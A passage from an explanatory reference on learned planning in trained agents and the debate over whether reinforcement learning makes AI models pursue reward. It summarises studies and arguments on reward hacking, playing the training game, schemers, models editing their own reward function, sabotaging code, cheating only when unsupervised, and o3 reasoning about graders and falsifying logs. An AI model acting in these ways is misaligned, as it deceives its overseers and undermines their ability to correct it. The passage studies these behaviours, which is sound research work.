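It is less clear how general this look-ahead is, because the researchers selected puzzles that favour it and followed only one line of play in each. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, but that this varies greatly between positions. Look-ahead also does not always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the analysis on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets",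 and attributed the failures to learned habits overriding the look-ahead.

### Search at the moment of choice and search compressed in training

According to Jenner and colleagues, this version of Leela's network learned by imitating the results of an earlier model's searches through possible continuations, so it did not discover look-ahead from reward. Training compressed those results into a network that produces its output in one pass.

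At one extreme, compressing search into a network can teach it only reactions, such as "attack two pieces at once with a knight", and none of the search that showed them to be good. At the other, the network learns a short version of the search itself. Jenner and colleagues' results suggest that Leela's network has some of each.

Searching at the moment of choice takes more computation but can solve more problems. On the hardest set of Sokoban levels, Guez and colleagues' best network solved 80% in less than 48 minutes of testing. A conventional tree search guided by a smaller network solved 94%, but took ten hours. AIXI's exhaustive planning would take far more computation than either.

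The amount of computation also limits how deep a compressed search can go. Leela's network has 15 layers, so it does the same amount of work on every position, however difficult. The Sokoban network can run for longer, but with diminishing benefit. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues adapted it to boards of any size and tested it in long zigzag corridors. It solved them on boards up to 15 squares wide but failed on wider ones, however long it ran. In 2025, they strengthened the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, and the network solved a level 40 squares wide. The learned procedure was general enough for larger boards, but training had tuned it to small ones.

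Learned planning makes it harder to predict what a trained agent will do in a new situation. An agent that has only learned reactions to cues should fail when those cues no longer indicate good moves, while an agent that searches may find a route it was never rewarded for in training.

### Planned words in language models

Language models also show some signs of hidden planning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

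When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model changed both the end of the line and the words leading up to it. They then inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their tools may have missed some.

Hanna and Ameisen define a model as planning if an internal representation of a later word causes it both to produce that word and to write a suitable lead-up. They tested Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the next word is "accountant". The largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always chose "a". When the researchers switched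 off features for the planned word, models that had been right did worse on "an". When they strengthened those features in models that had been wrong, the models did much better.

That is planning one word ahead, and the same models planned much less on rhyming couplets. Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, which made the larger models use a new rhyme with about 40% accuracy. But the new words leading up to that rhyme made it no more likely than the original words did. The models represented the sound they needed but selected the word only when they got near it, so they rarely planned over a whole line.

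*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows most clearly that a model can contain information without using it. The study covered three families of open models, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme better than a probe at the next word. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in the other models, which still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. Probes alone would have suggested that several models used a plan at the line break, when only Gemma-3-27B did.

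Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a simpler method on a wide range of models and found that altering a model's internal activity beforehand could change a later rhyme or the answer to a question. Ma and Rui note that in most of the open models that Maar and colleagues tested, this worked at the last word of the first line. Information about the rhyme would be present there even without planning, so changing it shows that the rhyme depends on the first line's last word, but not that the model has picked a particular word to aim for.

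None of this evidence links planning in language models to reinforcement learning. Hanna and Ameisen suggest a connection but did not test it. In pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" is given the correct "an" before it predicts the next word, so training penalises it little for failing to plan ahead. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistakes, so training may favour planning more strongly.

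Written reasoning does not always match what a model computes internally. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one. Internally, it had estimated the sum and worked out the last digit separately. Plans written before acting, like GPT-6 Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3, are better evidence than an explanation given after the answer, but researchers would have to change the plans to find out whether the model follows them.

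### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, however it was trained. A world model here means an estimate, for every state and action, of the probability of each possible next state.

The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and rules that never change. The agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as opening a cabinet and then fetching a pot, or a choice between such sequences. The depth n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in a sequence.

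The theorem applies even to agents that are quite unreliable. An agent's failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent reaches a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.5, this agent has to reach it at least 40% of the time. The theorem as stated requires this minimum success rate for every goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small set of those goals.

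Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, and P̂ the estimate that one can recover from the agent's choices. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P = 0.5, the depth n = 101 and δ = 0.5, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1, so the recovered estimate must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Increasing the depth to 401 halves the maximum error to 0.05, while reducing δ to 0 at the original depth lowers it only to about 0.07. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have learned an accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences.

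An agent's choices between goals reveal what it has learned about probabilities. Suppose a sticky cabinet opens on half of all attempts, and a robot can choose between two goals for its next 100 attempts: the cabinet opens at most 30 times, or it opens more than 30 times. The robot's first action shows which goal it is pursuing. A competent robot would choose the second goal. If the choice is repeated with higher thresholds, the robot should switch to the first goal at around 50, and one can infer the probability from that switch. A less reliable robot might switch too early or too late, but the error shrinks as a share of the total as the number of attempts grows.

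Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, nobody can recover even a partial world model from the choices of an agent with only immediate goals. Suppose a robot has to open a two-handled cabinet on its next action. It needs to know only which handle works more often. If it always pulls the left one, the success rates could be 90% for the left and 80% for the right, or 20% and 10%. Knowing the robot's choice still leaves each handle's rate anywhere from 0 to 100%.

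They also tested a version of the recovery method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error in the recovered model still shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that cannot fully observe their environment.

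Richens and colleagues caution that the theorem does not show that an agent uses its world model to plan. A huge lookup table, like the one that can imitate AIXI, could give the right first action for every goal without planning. One could still work out how often the sticky cabinet opens by querying the table enough times. The table contains the world model in the sense that its answers hold enough information to reconstruct it.

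The theorem also doesn't establish whether training will produce such an agent. Its conditions resemble "long-horizon training on diverse tasks" but differ in two ways. Depth is the number of sub-goals that the agent can reach in sequence, while the training horizon is the number of steps over which training adds up reward. The tasks vary in their goals but share one visible world, so they lack the hidden differences that make exploration worth learning.

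### Whether long horizons or varied tasks caused the planning

Guez and colleagues came closest to testing variety, training networks on 1,000, 10,000 or 900,000 Sokoban levels. With 10,000 levels, their larger network did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while a smaller network did 33.5 points worse. With 1,000 levels, the networks solved a smaller share even of their training levels. Guez and colleagues think a larger set contains enough easy levels to lead the agent gradually to harder ones.

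Training on more levels therefore helped the networks learn the game. The researchers measured how many levels the networks solved but did not check which networks had learned to plan, and every level in the comparison came from the same game. A single game with varied layouts was enough to produce planning, so planning does not require a wide range of tasks. It remains unclear whether a wider range would make planning more likely.

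The effect of the training horizon is even less clear, because the Sokoban studies did not train the same network with different horizons and compare its plans. A longer horizon could plausibly encourage planning in Sokoban, where an early push can ruin a level many steps later. An agent trained to care only about the next reward would have little reason to avoid that push. LaMer's higher Sokoban scores came from giving credit across attempts, and Jiang and colleagues did not look inside the model for plans.

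There is better evidence that the network's design matters. Guez and colleagues gave a simpler recurrent network the same kind of training, but it gained nothing from extra thinking time. It solved 74% of levels, against 99% for the network with a memory laid out like the board. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network without recurrence and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but left the role of the environment and other training conditions to future work.

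A proper test of whether long horizons and diverse tasks produce planning would vary the two separately and alter the plans inside each network. It would have to compare networks that solve the same share of levels, because a network that had barely learned the game would have few plans, whatever horizon it was trained with.

### What the plans are for

In Sokoban, pushing a box onto a target earns a point and finishing the level earns ten more. An agent trying to put boxes on targets would therefore plan the same routes as one trying to earn points. The experiments changed the route but not its destination, so they cannot distinguish between these agents. In chess, a network that represents a future rook move might be aiming to win or only reproducing what the search program it imitated would have done.

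The best clue comes from Taufeeque and colleagues' 2025 study, which traces where the values in the plan come from. Positive values spread from target squares and negative ones from obstacles. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, but the values along a path do not reflect its length. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route joins up first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer one.

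They describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a learned system that runs its own optimisation, and say that its learned values differ harmlessly from the training reward. In this network, at least, planning appears to follow features of the board rather than a running calculation of points. But the network receives only an image of the board, so it never sees its score, and it has no way to change it. An agent that can do both might learn to plan differently.

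## Arguments over whether reward becomes the goal

Unlike the Sokoban network, the agents in the case for reward-seeking train on many unrelated tasks and understand that their work receives a score.

### What very different tasks have in common

Suppose the soup robot also has to write computer programs, answer medical questions and play chess. Putting soup on the table and delivering checkmate each help with only one task. But on every task, training strengthens whatever scores well, so an agent that works out what will score well can use that method on all of them.

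The agent could instead learn a separate aim for each kind of task, which would work equally well as long as each aim matched the scoring. Suppose people grade 100 medical answers and are wrong about three of them. An agent that always gives the true answer scores 97, while an agent that works out what the graders believe scores 100. The second agent loses its advantage if it misjudges the graders on three questions.

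Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) develops this argument at length. Cotra imagines a company that trains a model called Alex to do scientific work on a computer. After pretraining and imitation, Alex goes through reinforcement learning on a wide mix of tasks, with rewards based partly on human judgement. Cotra assumes that this makes Alex a creative planner with a broad understanding of the world. She argues that Alex would also understand its own training, because human feedback reveals what the graders know and want, and because a model that can do AI research has to know how models learn.

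Such a model would do best by "playing the training game", Cotra's term for making its behaviour look as good as possible to its graders and disregarding their intentions whenever those conflict with reward. For example, if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more reward by hiding any evidence that the Earth goes round the Sun. A model that manages a supply chain might improve the chain's daily efficiency and neglect its resilience to rare crises, because people notice only the efficiency.

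Cotra thinks more careful grading would not remove the incentive to play the training game. Alex would still do best by exploiting whatever mistakes the better graders made, and if the company added tests for dishonesty, Alex would gain by learning to recognise them. Honesty could at best earn as much reward as playing the training game, and only if no situation in training rewarded dishonesty.

This comparison of how much reward the strategies earn does not settle whether training would find the better one. Cotra thinks it would be risky to rely on training being powerful enough to produce such a capable model but too weak to find a strategy that reliably earns more. Models with different goals could also all play the training game. Cotra points out that even a model that wanted to help humanity would have to play, or training would push it away from that goal. Her argument therefore supports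 the prediction that a capable model will plan for reward during training, but not that it will ultimately value reward.

### Several motives that earn the same reward

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes which goals would be consistent with training. It treats an AI's behaviour as the product of many "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence its actions and that gain or lose influence during training. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to a particular result. This definition covers only how the AI behaves, not how it works internally.

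Mallen and Shlegeris use the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from another model. The agent's actions affect the tests and the score, which determine the reward. The reward determines which patterns will have influence when people use the finished AI, and that influence affects what happens in the world afterwards. Three kinds of motivation would do as well as possible in this process:

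- Fitness-seekers aim at reward, or at something closely connected to it, such as keeping their influence over the AI's behaviour.
- Schemers aim at a later result, such as long-term power, and pursue reward because it helps them keep their influence until then.
- "Kludges" are mixtures of narrower aims, such as passing tests and flattering the scoring model, that together produce the highest reward.

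Varied training makes an AI less likely to end up with a kludge of specialised aims. An AI entering a new environment has no aim specific to that environment, but it may already know what would score well. Patterns that act on this knowledge earn the reward, so training strengthens them. However, Mallen and Shlegeris also think it plausible that developers will use only a handful of scoring methods, in which case one aim for each method might be enough. For example, a thousand programming tasks can differ in content but all give reward for passing tests. This argument therefore depends on variety in what earns reward, whereas the variety that makes exploration worth learning comes from hidden facts about each task.

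Even if training gives an agent a single general aim, that aim need not be reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that reward has no special status among the aims close to it. One agent might aim at the reward for the whole episode, and another at the return that training credits to its current action. If the only reward comes at the end and training does not discount it, the two quantities are equal and the agents behave identically. The dispute about reward-seeking is over which of the goals consistent with the training rewards the agent learns. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) calls these goals the "training-compatible goal set" and assumes that the agent learns one of them.

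### How variety could favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* (2026) expresses the argument about varied training as a small mathematical model. It defines reward-seeking more broadly than this reference does. It counts any AI model that habitually reasons about getting reward and acts on that reasoning, whether it values reward as an end or as a means.

Let p be the probability that a model reasons about reward in a given environment. Let s be its average reward when it does, and l its average reward when it relies on skills specific to that environment. Its expected reward is

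J = p·s + (1 − p)·l.

Training adjusts s and l, and it adjusts p through a number z, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The rate at which J rises with z is

p(1 − p)(s − l).

Reasoning about reward therefore becomes more common if it earns more than local skill does, but only slowly if it starts out rare. At p = 0.01 and s − l = 0.1, p grows at a rate of only about 0.001. Meanwhile, the model uses its local skills in 99% of its attempts, so they get nearly all the practice. If l catches up with s before p has grown much, the pressure towards reward-seeking disappears.

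Having many environments changes this if reward-seeking carries over between them and local skills do not. Suppose practice in any other environment is a tenth as useful as practice in the environment itself. With 101 environments, a habit that carries over would grow 11 times as fast as with one, while each local skill would grow no faster. In the simulations, which used up to 10,000 environments, reward-seeking took more environments to become dominant when it was rarer at the start.

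These results depend on the assumptions, several of which *Physics of RL* calls unrealistic, and nobody has yet checked the results by training a language model. The post also acknowledges that a model could earn full reward by memorising a table of good actions without ever representing reward. A commenter objected that reward-seeking might add little to skill at a particular task, since knowing that a test measures speed does not teach a model to write fast programs. The commenter added that arithmetic, like reward-seeking, is useful across many environments, and someone replied that the same is probably true of most of the abstract reasoning skills developers want. Training on varied tasks therefore favours many general skills, and reward-seeking competes with the others.

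### Reward in the update formula

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) rejects the inference that an agent will aim at reward because training selects for reward. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, changes the network's weights θ after each episode as follows:

θ ← θ + α Σₜ Gₜ ∇_θ log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ).

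Here π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took at step t, given the history so far. The gradient ∇_θ gives the direction of change in the weights that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, and α is a small number that scales the change.

Suppose the soup robot opens the left cabinet with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and the right one otherwise. x starts at 0, so the probability is 50%. The robot opens the left cabinet and then earns a return of 7. The gradient is 1 minus the probability, or 0.5, so with α = 0.1 the update adds 0.1 × 7 × 0.5 = 0.35 to x. This raises the probability of opening the left cabinet to about 59%. A return of 14 would have raised it to about 67%, and a return of 0 would have left it unchanged.

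The return determines how far x moves, but it is not an input to the policy. After the update, the robot is more likely to open the left cabinet but has no record of the 7 points. It may never have received that number, and it may have no concept of a score.

The formula also doesn't specify which computations grow stronger. Turner gives the example of someone who goes out for pizza with friends. The thoughts that led to the first bite might be that the friends are fun and the restaurant is close, and the pleasure of eating strengthens those thoughts. If the person had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would have grown stronger. In Turner's view, an agent becomes focused on reward most directly when it already makes some decisions because of reward and training strengthens that tendency. If a robot that tidies rubbish in a blue room has no such thoughts,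 Turner sees no more reason to expect it to start valuing reward than to start valuing blue walls.

Turner's "reward optimizer" is essentially a reward-seeker that also gets a lot of reward. When it can either get reward or complete the task, but not both, it reliably chooses reward. An agent can fit this description without representing reward explicitly.

Turner agrees that training selects for reward, but thinks this isn't enough to show that reward becomes an agent's main goal. Training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, as with the red doors in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes without making that their overriding aim. Turner does expect capable agents to value reward somewhat, but less than other things.

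Turner makes an exception for AIXI, which explicitly maximises reward, but denies that it is the limit of any real-world intelligence trained by reinforcement learning. In a later comment, Turner counted a system as optimising reward if most of its optimising comes from an explicit search over future reward, as AIXI's does.

### What the agent tries during training

The same formula also supports the other side. When γ = 1, the average update over many episodes moves the weights in the direction that raises expected return fastest. If aiming for reward earns slightly more than aiming for the task, the updates partly favour aiming for reward. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Cotra names as the main influence on her views, raised this objection in the comments on Turner's essay. He expected training to select policies that choose the actions they expect to earn reward, because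 such policies would tend to outperform ones that try to complete the task.

Turner argues in part that training can strengthen only what the agent tries. Suppose a button in the robot's kitchen gives 100 points, but the robot presses it in only one episode in a million. Over 10,000 training episodes, the robot has about a 1% chance of ever pressing it. If it never does, no update will reinforce pressing it. An agent that wants to tidy rubbish and understands its training might also avoid the button on purpose, because pressing it would make the agent want to press buttons.

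Christiano doubted that limited exploration could leave an agent aiming at the task instead of reward, unless the reward function matched the task perfectly in practice. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that an agent's early successes could lead it to like the task, the reward or both. If it came to like the task and was by then intelligent enough to understand its situation, it might avoid experiences that would change what it liked.

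Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought this less plausible if reward always differed slightly from the task. A model that learns from human feedback, for example, can almost always earn slightly more reward by working out which answer the person will rate most highly. Byrnes answered that other features of training, such as penalties on large weights, may outweigh this small advantage.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on how often, and by how much, reward in training differs from success at the task, and also on how often the model reasons about reward. The toy model combines these factors in the formula p(1 − p)(s − l). If reasoning about reward gains a full point on 2% of tasks, and the model does it in 1% of its attempts, the pressure is about 0.0002. If it gains a full point on half the tasks, and the model does it in 10% of its attempts, the pressure is 0.045, more than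 200 times as strong.

Even when training often rewards behaviour that developers did not intend, agents may learn different things from it. Suppose one test of a program has the wrong expected answer, and a coding agent gets more reward by writing that answer into its program. Training might strengthen an aim for reward or a narrow habit of matching faulty tests. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that the agent might instead keep its good intentions but come to believe that its developers want it to do this. If the developers then corrected that belief, the well-intentioned agent should stop, while a reward-seeker would continue wherever doing so still scored well.

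The order of events in training can also matter. If an agent tries a crude trick early and loses reward for it, it may never try a subtler version that would have earned reward. Mallen and Shlegeris consider this kind of dependence on history somewhat plausible and say their model would be of little help if the dependence were strong.

### Instructions, hidden scoring and pretraining

Varied tasks have more in common than reward. Each of the long tasks used to train T1, for example, came with an instruction and a program that checked the result. An agent can apply the rule "follow the instruction" to all of them, just as it can apply the rule "do what will score well".

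Turner's essay anticipates part of this point. It allows that a broad set of tasks might all strengthen thinking about reward, while each task strengthens its own specialised skills only in its own context. But it adds that training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities. Following instructions competes with thinking about reward more strongly than the specialised skills do, because it is also practised on every task.

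If following instructions always earned full reward, reward-seeking would have no advantage over instruction-following under the common-feature argument. Developers can try to bring this about by improving the scoring. They can also change the instructions to match what the scoring rewards, a method called inoculation prompting. For instance, if a coding task rewards only passing tests, the instructions could tell the model to pass them by any means. A model that exploits a faulty test is then following instructions. According to Mallen and Shlegeris, this should make instruction-following more likely to survive training.

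A reward-seeker must also be able to work out how it is scored, though it need not see the reward itself. T1's checking program is hidden from the model, but a model trained on text about software testing can infer that hidden tests exist and roughly what they check. If a model can predict the score only from the instruction, it can do no better than follow the instruction.

Even an agent that sees a score could aim at several different things. Cotra distinguishes the number recorded in the company's data centre, a high score entered by human graders, and the graders' belief that the model is doing well. These rise and fall together in ordinary training. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an agent that aims at the number in a log file. If it cannot edit the file, it has to do well at its tasks to raise the number, and training strengthens this motivation. If it can edit the file without changing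 the reward that training uses, it can get the number it wants, but training does not strengthen the motivation.

Pretraining could predispose a language model towards either following instructions or seeking reward. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith argues that because pretraining uses so much human writing, models must understand ideas such as helpfulness and honesty very early. He thinks this makes those ideas more likely to shape the models' goals. But human writing also contains much about examinations, incentives and AI systems that chase reward, so the same reasoning applies to reward-seeking.

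In 2025, Turner added to his essay that he had not understood in 2022 that pretraining could supply thoughts about reward early in reinforcement learning. He wrote that training on human feedback may well strengthen such thoughts, and that only evidence can settle the question. His concession about pretraining considerably weakens his original argument as applied to language models, because a model that already thinks about reward does not have to discover the idea during reinforcement learning.

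A model's starting tendencies can also last through training. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying some of the reward hacks that would have earned reward. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it tries first. Two models given the same training and rewards could therefore end up with different aims.

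Pretraining may also affect whose reward a model would seek. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) notes that people usually write about an AI model as a single entity with one name. A model that began to seek reward might therefore seek it for every copy of itself, beyond its own episode. The post's evidence for this is weak and comes mainly from the reasoning of one model that researchers deliberately trained to hack its rewards.

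Mallen and Shlegeris expect the influence of pretraining to fade as reinforcement learning continues, but other pressures remain, and these conflict. A single aim may be simpler for a network to store than many separate ones, which favours reward-seeking over a kludge of aims and habits. But ready-made habits are quicker than reasoning about reward, which favours the kludge. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) adds that the model leaves out the effect of an AI's reflection on its motives, which might matter more than any of these pressures.

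### Long tasks and persistent goals

The arguments so far concern the variety of training tasks more than their length. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued separately that being good at long tasks is more or less the same thing as behaving as if one wants something.

A long task in a complicated world runs into obstacles that nobody could have listed beforehand. An agent that drifted to a new target after each obstacle would rarely finish, so an agent that does finish must keep returning to the same target. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", which implies nothing about the agent's feelings or internal workings. We would not normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but the description would start to seem apt if the blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples.

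It would be hard to avoid this by having an AI write out a complete plan for people to follow. If a project has 30 points at which either of two things could happen, the plan needs more than a billion branches. Soares describes a reasoner as a way of compressing such a plan, because it only has to work out responses to what actually happens.

Soares adds that the target the agent keeps returning to may not be the one it was trained on. Evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, but produced people who want good meals, warm nights and the admiration of their friends. Their invention of birth control showed that passing on genes had never been their goal. Soares expects trained AI systems to pursue a similarly messy mix of things that correlated with success in training.

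Christiano replied in the comments to Soares's post that a model that is good at finding the action that would produce the most X may be equally good at doing so for Y. In that case, whoever writes the prompt chooses the target. Arguments about the danger of AI usually depend on goals that people cannot easily control, and success at long tasks does not show that a model has such goals. A soup-making robot that uses a saucepan when the pot is missing is persistent, but if it switches to making tea when asked, its target came from the request. If it keeps making soup, the target is its own.

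Another commenter described a six-month project in which a person rates each hour of an AI's work by how much it seems to help. The training horizon is then one hour, so an AI trained this way might complete the whole project while aiming only at the next rating.

Christiano nevertheless considers reward-seeking fairly likely, for a reason closer to the common-feature argument. He thinks a system that earns high reward in many different situations is particularly likely to want reward, or something consistently connected with it. He expects this tendency to grow as models become more generally competent, and doesn't think long tasks play a special role.

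Persistence and reward-seeking can therefore occur separately. A robot that makes soup despite locked cabinets and a broken stove, and ignores a button that would raise its score, has a persistent goal but does not seek reward. A model that answers each question with whatever it predicts the grader will score highly may be seeking reward, even if it pursues no goal beyond the current answer.

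## Tests of whether trained models pursue reward

The most direct test of reward-seeking makes a model choose between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward. Suppose the soup robot finds two switches in a kitchen. One adds 10 points to its score but locks the cabinets, so it can't cook. The other turns off scoring but lets it cook. A robot whose goal is to make soup should press the second switch, and a reward-seeker should press the first.

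The result would mean little unless the robot understood what the switches do, because otherwise its choice would be a guess. The choice must also not have come up in training, because a robot that earned points by pressing switches might press one out of habit. The researchers also need to swap the switches' effects, to check that the choice follows the reward and not the colour or position of a switch. Language models can also recognise a test. A reward-seeking model that thinks the choice is a test of loyalty may choose the task because it expects the testers to mark that answer highly.

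For a positive result, Turner requires a model to choose a higher reward signal over completing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, after ordinary reinforcement learning and without instructions or examples that taught it to maximise reward. The model must also try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward. Turner predicts that ordinary training will not produce such a model. The requirement to influence the reward signal is stricter than the definition used here, which an agent could meet by always choosing the action that scores best, without touching the scoring system.

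### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Early experiments avoided the problem of suspicion by using small game-playing networks. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

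A raw score can obscure this failure by making the agent appear to partly understand its goal. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) found that the trained agent got the coin in 59% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The trained agent's small lead may have come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava, and it kept running to the right after it had passed the coin.

The replication used 100,000 different training levels, but that variety did not help because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in just 2% of levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent could find coins anywhere in a level if it had trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth. What an agent learns to pursue therefore depends more on which features training separates from reward than on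 how many tasks the training contains.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests. They had learned to pursue keys, which had helped them get reward in training, and they kept collecting them even though the spare keys were worthless and the delay lowered their discounted return.

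These results count against the idea that an agent must end up pursuing whatever reward it trained on. They are weaker evidence about language models, because these networks, like the Sokoban one, never received their reward as an input. The games also never offered reward separately from the task, since touching the coin both completed the task and earned the reward.

### What cheating leaves open

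Turner argues that "reward hacking" has long referred to two different behaviours, so a language model that cheats may not be seeking reward, even if it looks that way. In one, an AI tries to increase the reward number for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the program that computes it. In the other, often called specification gaming, it only finds an unintended way to score well. Turner thinks almost all observed cases are of the second kind.

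Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) tested whether a model trained on tasks that rewarded increasingly serious forms of cheating would edit its own reward function when given the chance. It did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner takes this as evidence that models do not care about tampering with reward. However, the model had never trained on that edit, so even a few cases show that training on other forms of cheating can lead a model to tamper with its reward function.

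A later Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on some of Anthropic's real coding tasks. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in unrelated tests and sometimes tried to sabotage code. Telling the model that cheating was acceptable, a form of inoculation prompting, prevented much of this misbehaviour.

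The model had evidently learned more than a narrow habit. But sabotage in an unrelated test earns no reward. The model may instead have learned to act like a bad character, which would explain the wider misbehaviour at least as well as reward-seeking would. The researchers had also given the model knowledge of how to cheat, so the study does not show how often ordinary training would have the same effect.

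*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) used simpler tasks that researchers can rerun and retrain models on. It adapted *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small grid worlds with two scores: the reward the agent receives, and a hidden score that also reflects whether it behaved safely. The models saw the grid as text. The prompt specified which symbol represented them and which moves they could make, but not the aim of the task or how it was scored.

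In one world, a shortcut crosses a hazardous area, and taking it loses the agent points only when a supervisor is present. The hidden score deducts the points either way. GPT-5-mini's average reward was 28.1, but its hidden score was 13.4. All four models that Çağatan and Zhao tested preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. A reward-seeker that knew the rule would also have produced a gap between reward and hidden score, but by using the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent.

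In another world, the agent is a boat that should complete laps of a circuit. GPT-5-mini appeared to hack the reward by moving back and forth between two squares, which earned it 9.4 on average. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned more, 24.1, by going round the circuit as intended.

Good behaviour can be just as misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the best hidden score in a world that tests whether agents resist being switched off, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off-switch square for an item to collect.

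Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to maximise the reward they received. The models' reward rose, but their hidden scores did not improve and sometimes fell. Assigning credit to each action more precisely, prompting the models to explore and adding a bonus for randomness did not solve the problem. Çağatan and Zhao attribute it to the models' initial competence, which led them to settle on a fairly successful strategy before discovering a safer one. This explanation concerns exploration during training and does not require the models to desire reward.

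### Models that reason about their graders

Some language models write about their graders while deciding what to do, which is more direct evidence of motive than a high score. In 2026, OpenAI published a study of "metagaming", its term for reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. The study examined part of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to decide whether to give a safety board a false copy of its earlier survey answers. A version from late in the training wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation".

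Metagaming rose during this training, both in tests of the model's honesty and in hard engineering tasks. In the honesty and safety tests, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on such tests. Metagaming also increased in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the rise.

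Reasoning about reward did not always change what the model did. In the survey test, the model considered more and more theories about what would earn reward, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. Successful reward hacking also stayed very rare across the training tasks. OpenAI ran some of the tests from Anthropic's study of cheating and found no sign of the wider misbehaviour seen in that study.

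Safety training had mixed effects on metagaming. Between the late version and the released o3, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs in a test about falsifying logs, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where a high score would block the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the large drop in the first test happened because the model's motives improved or because it stopped writing down such thoughts.

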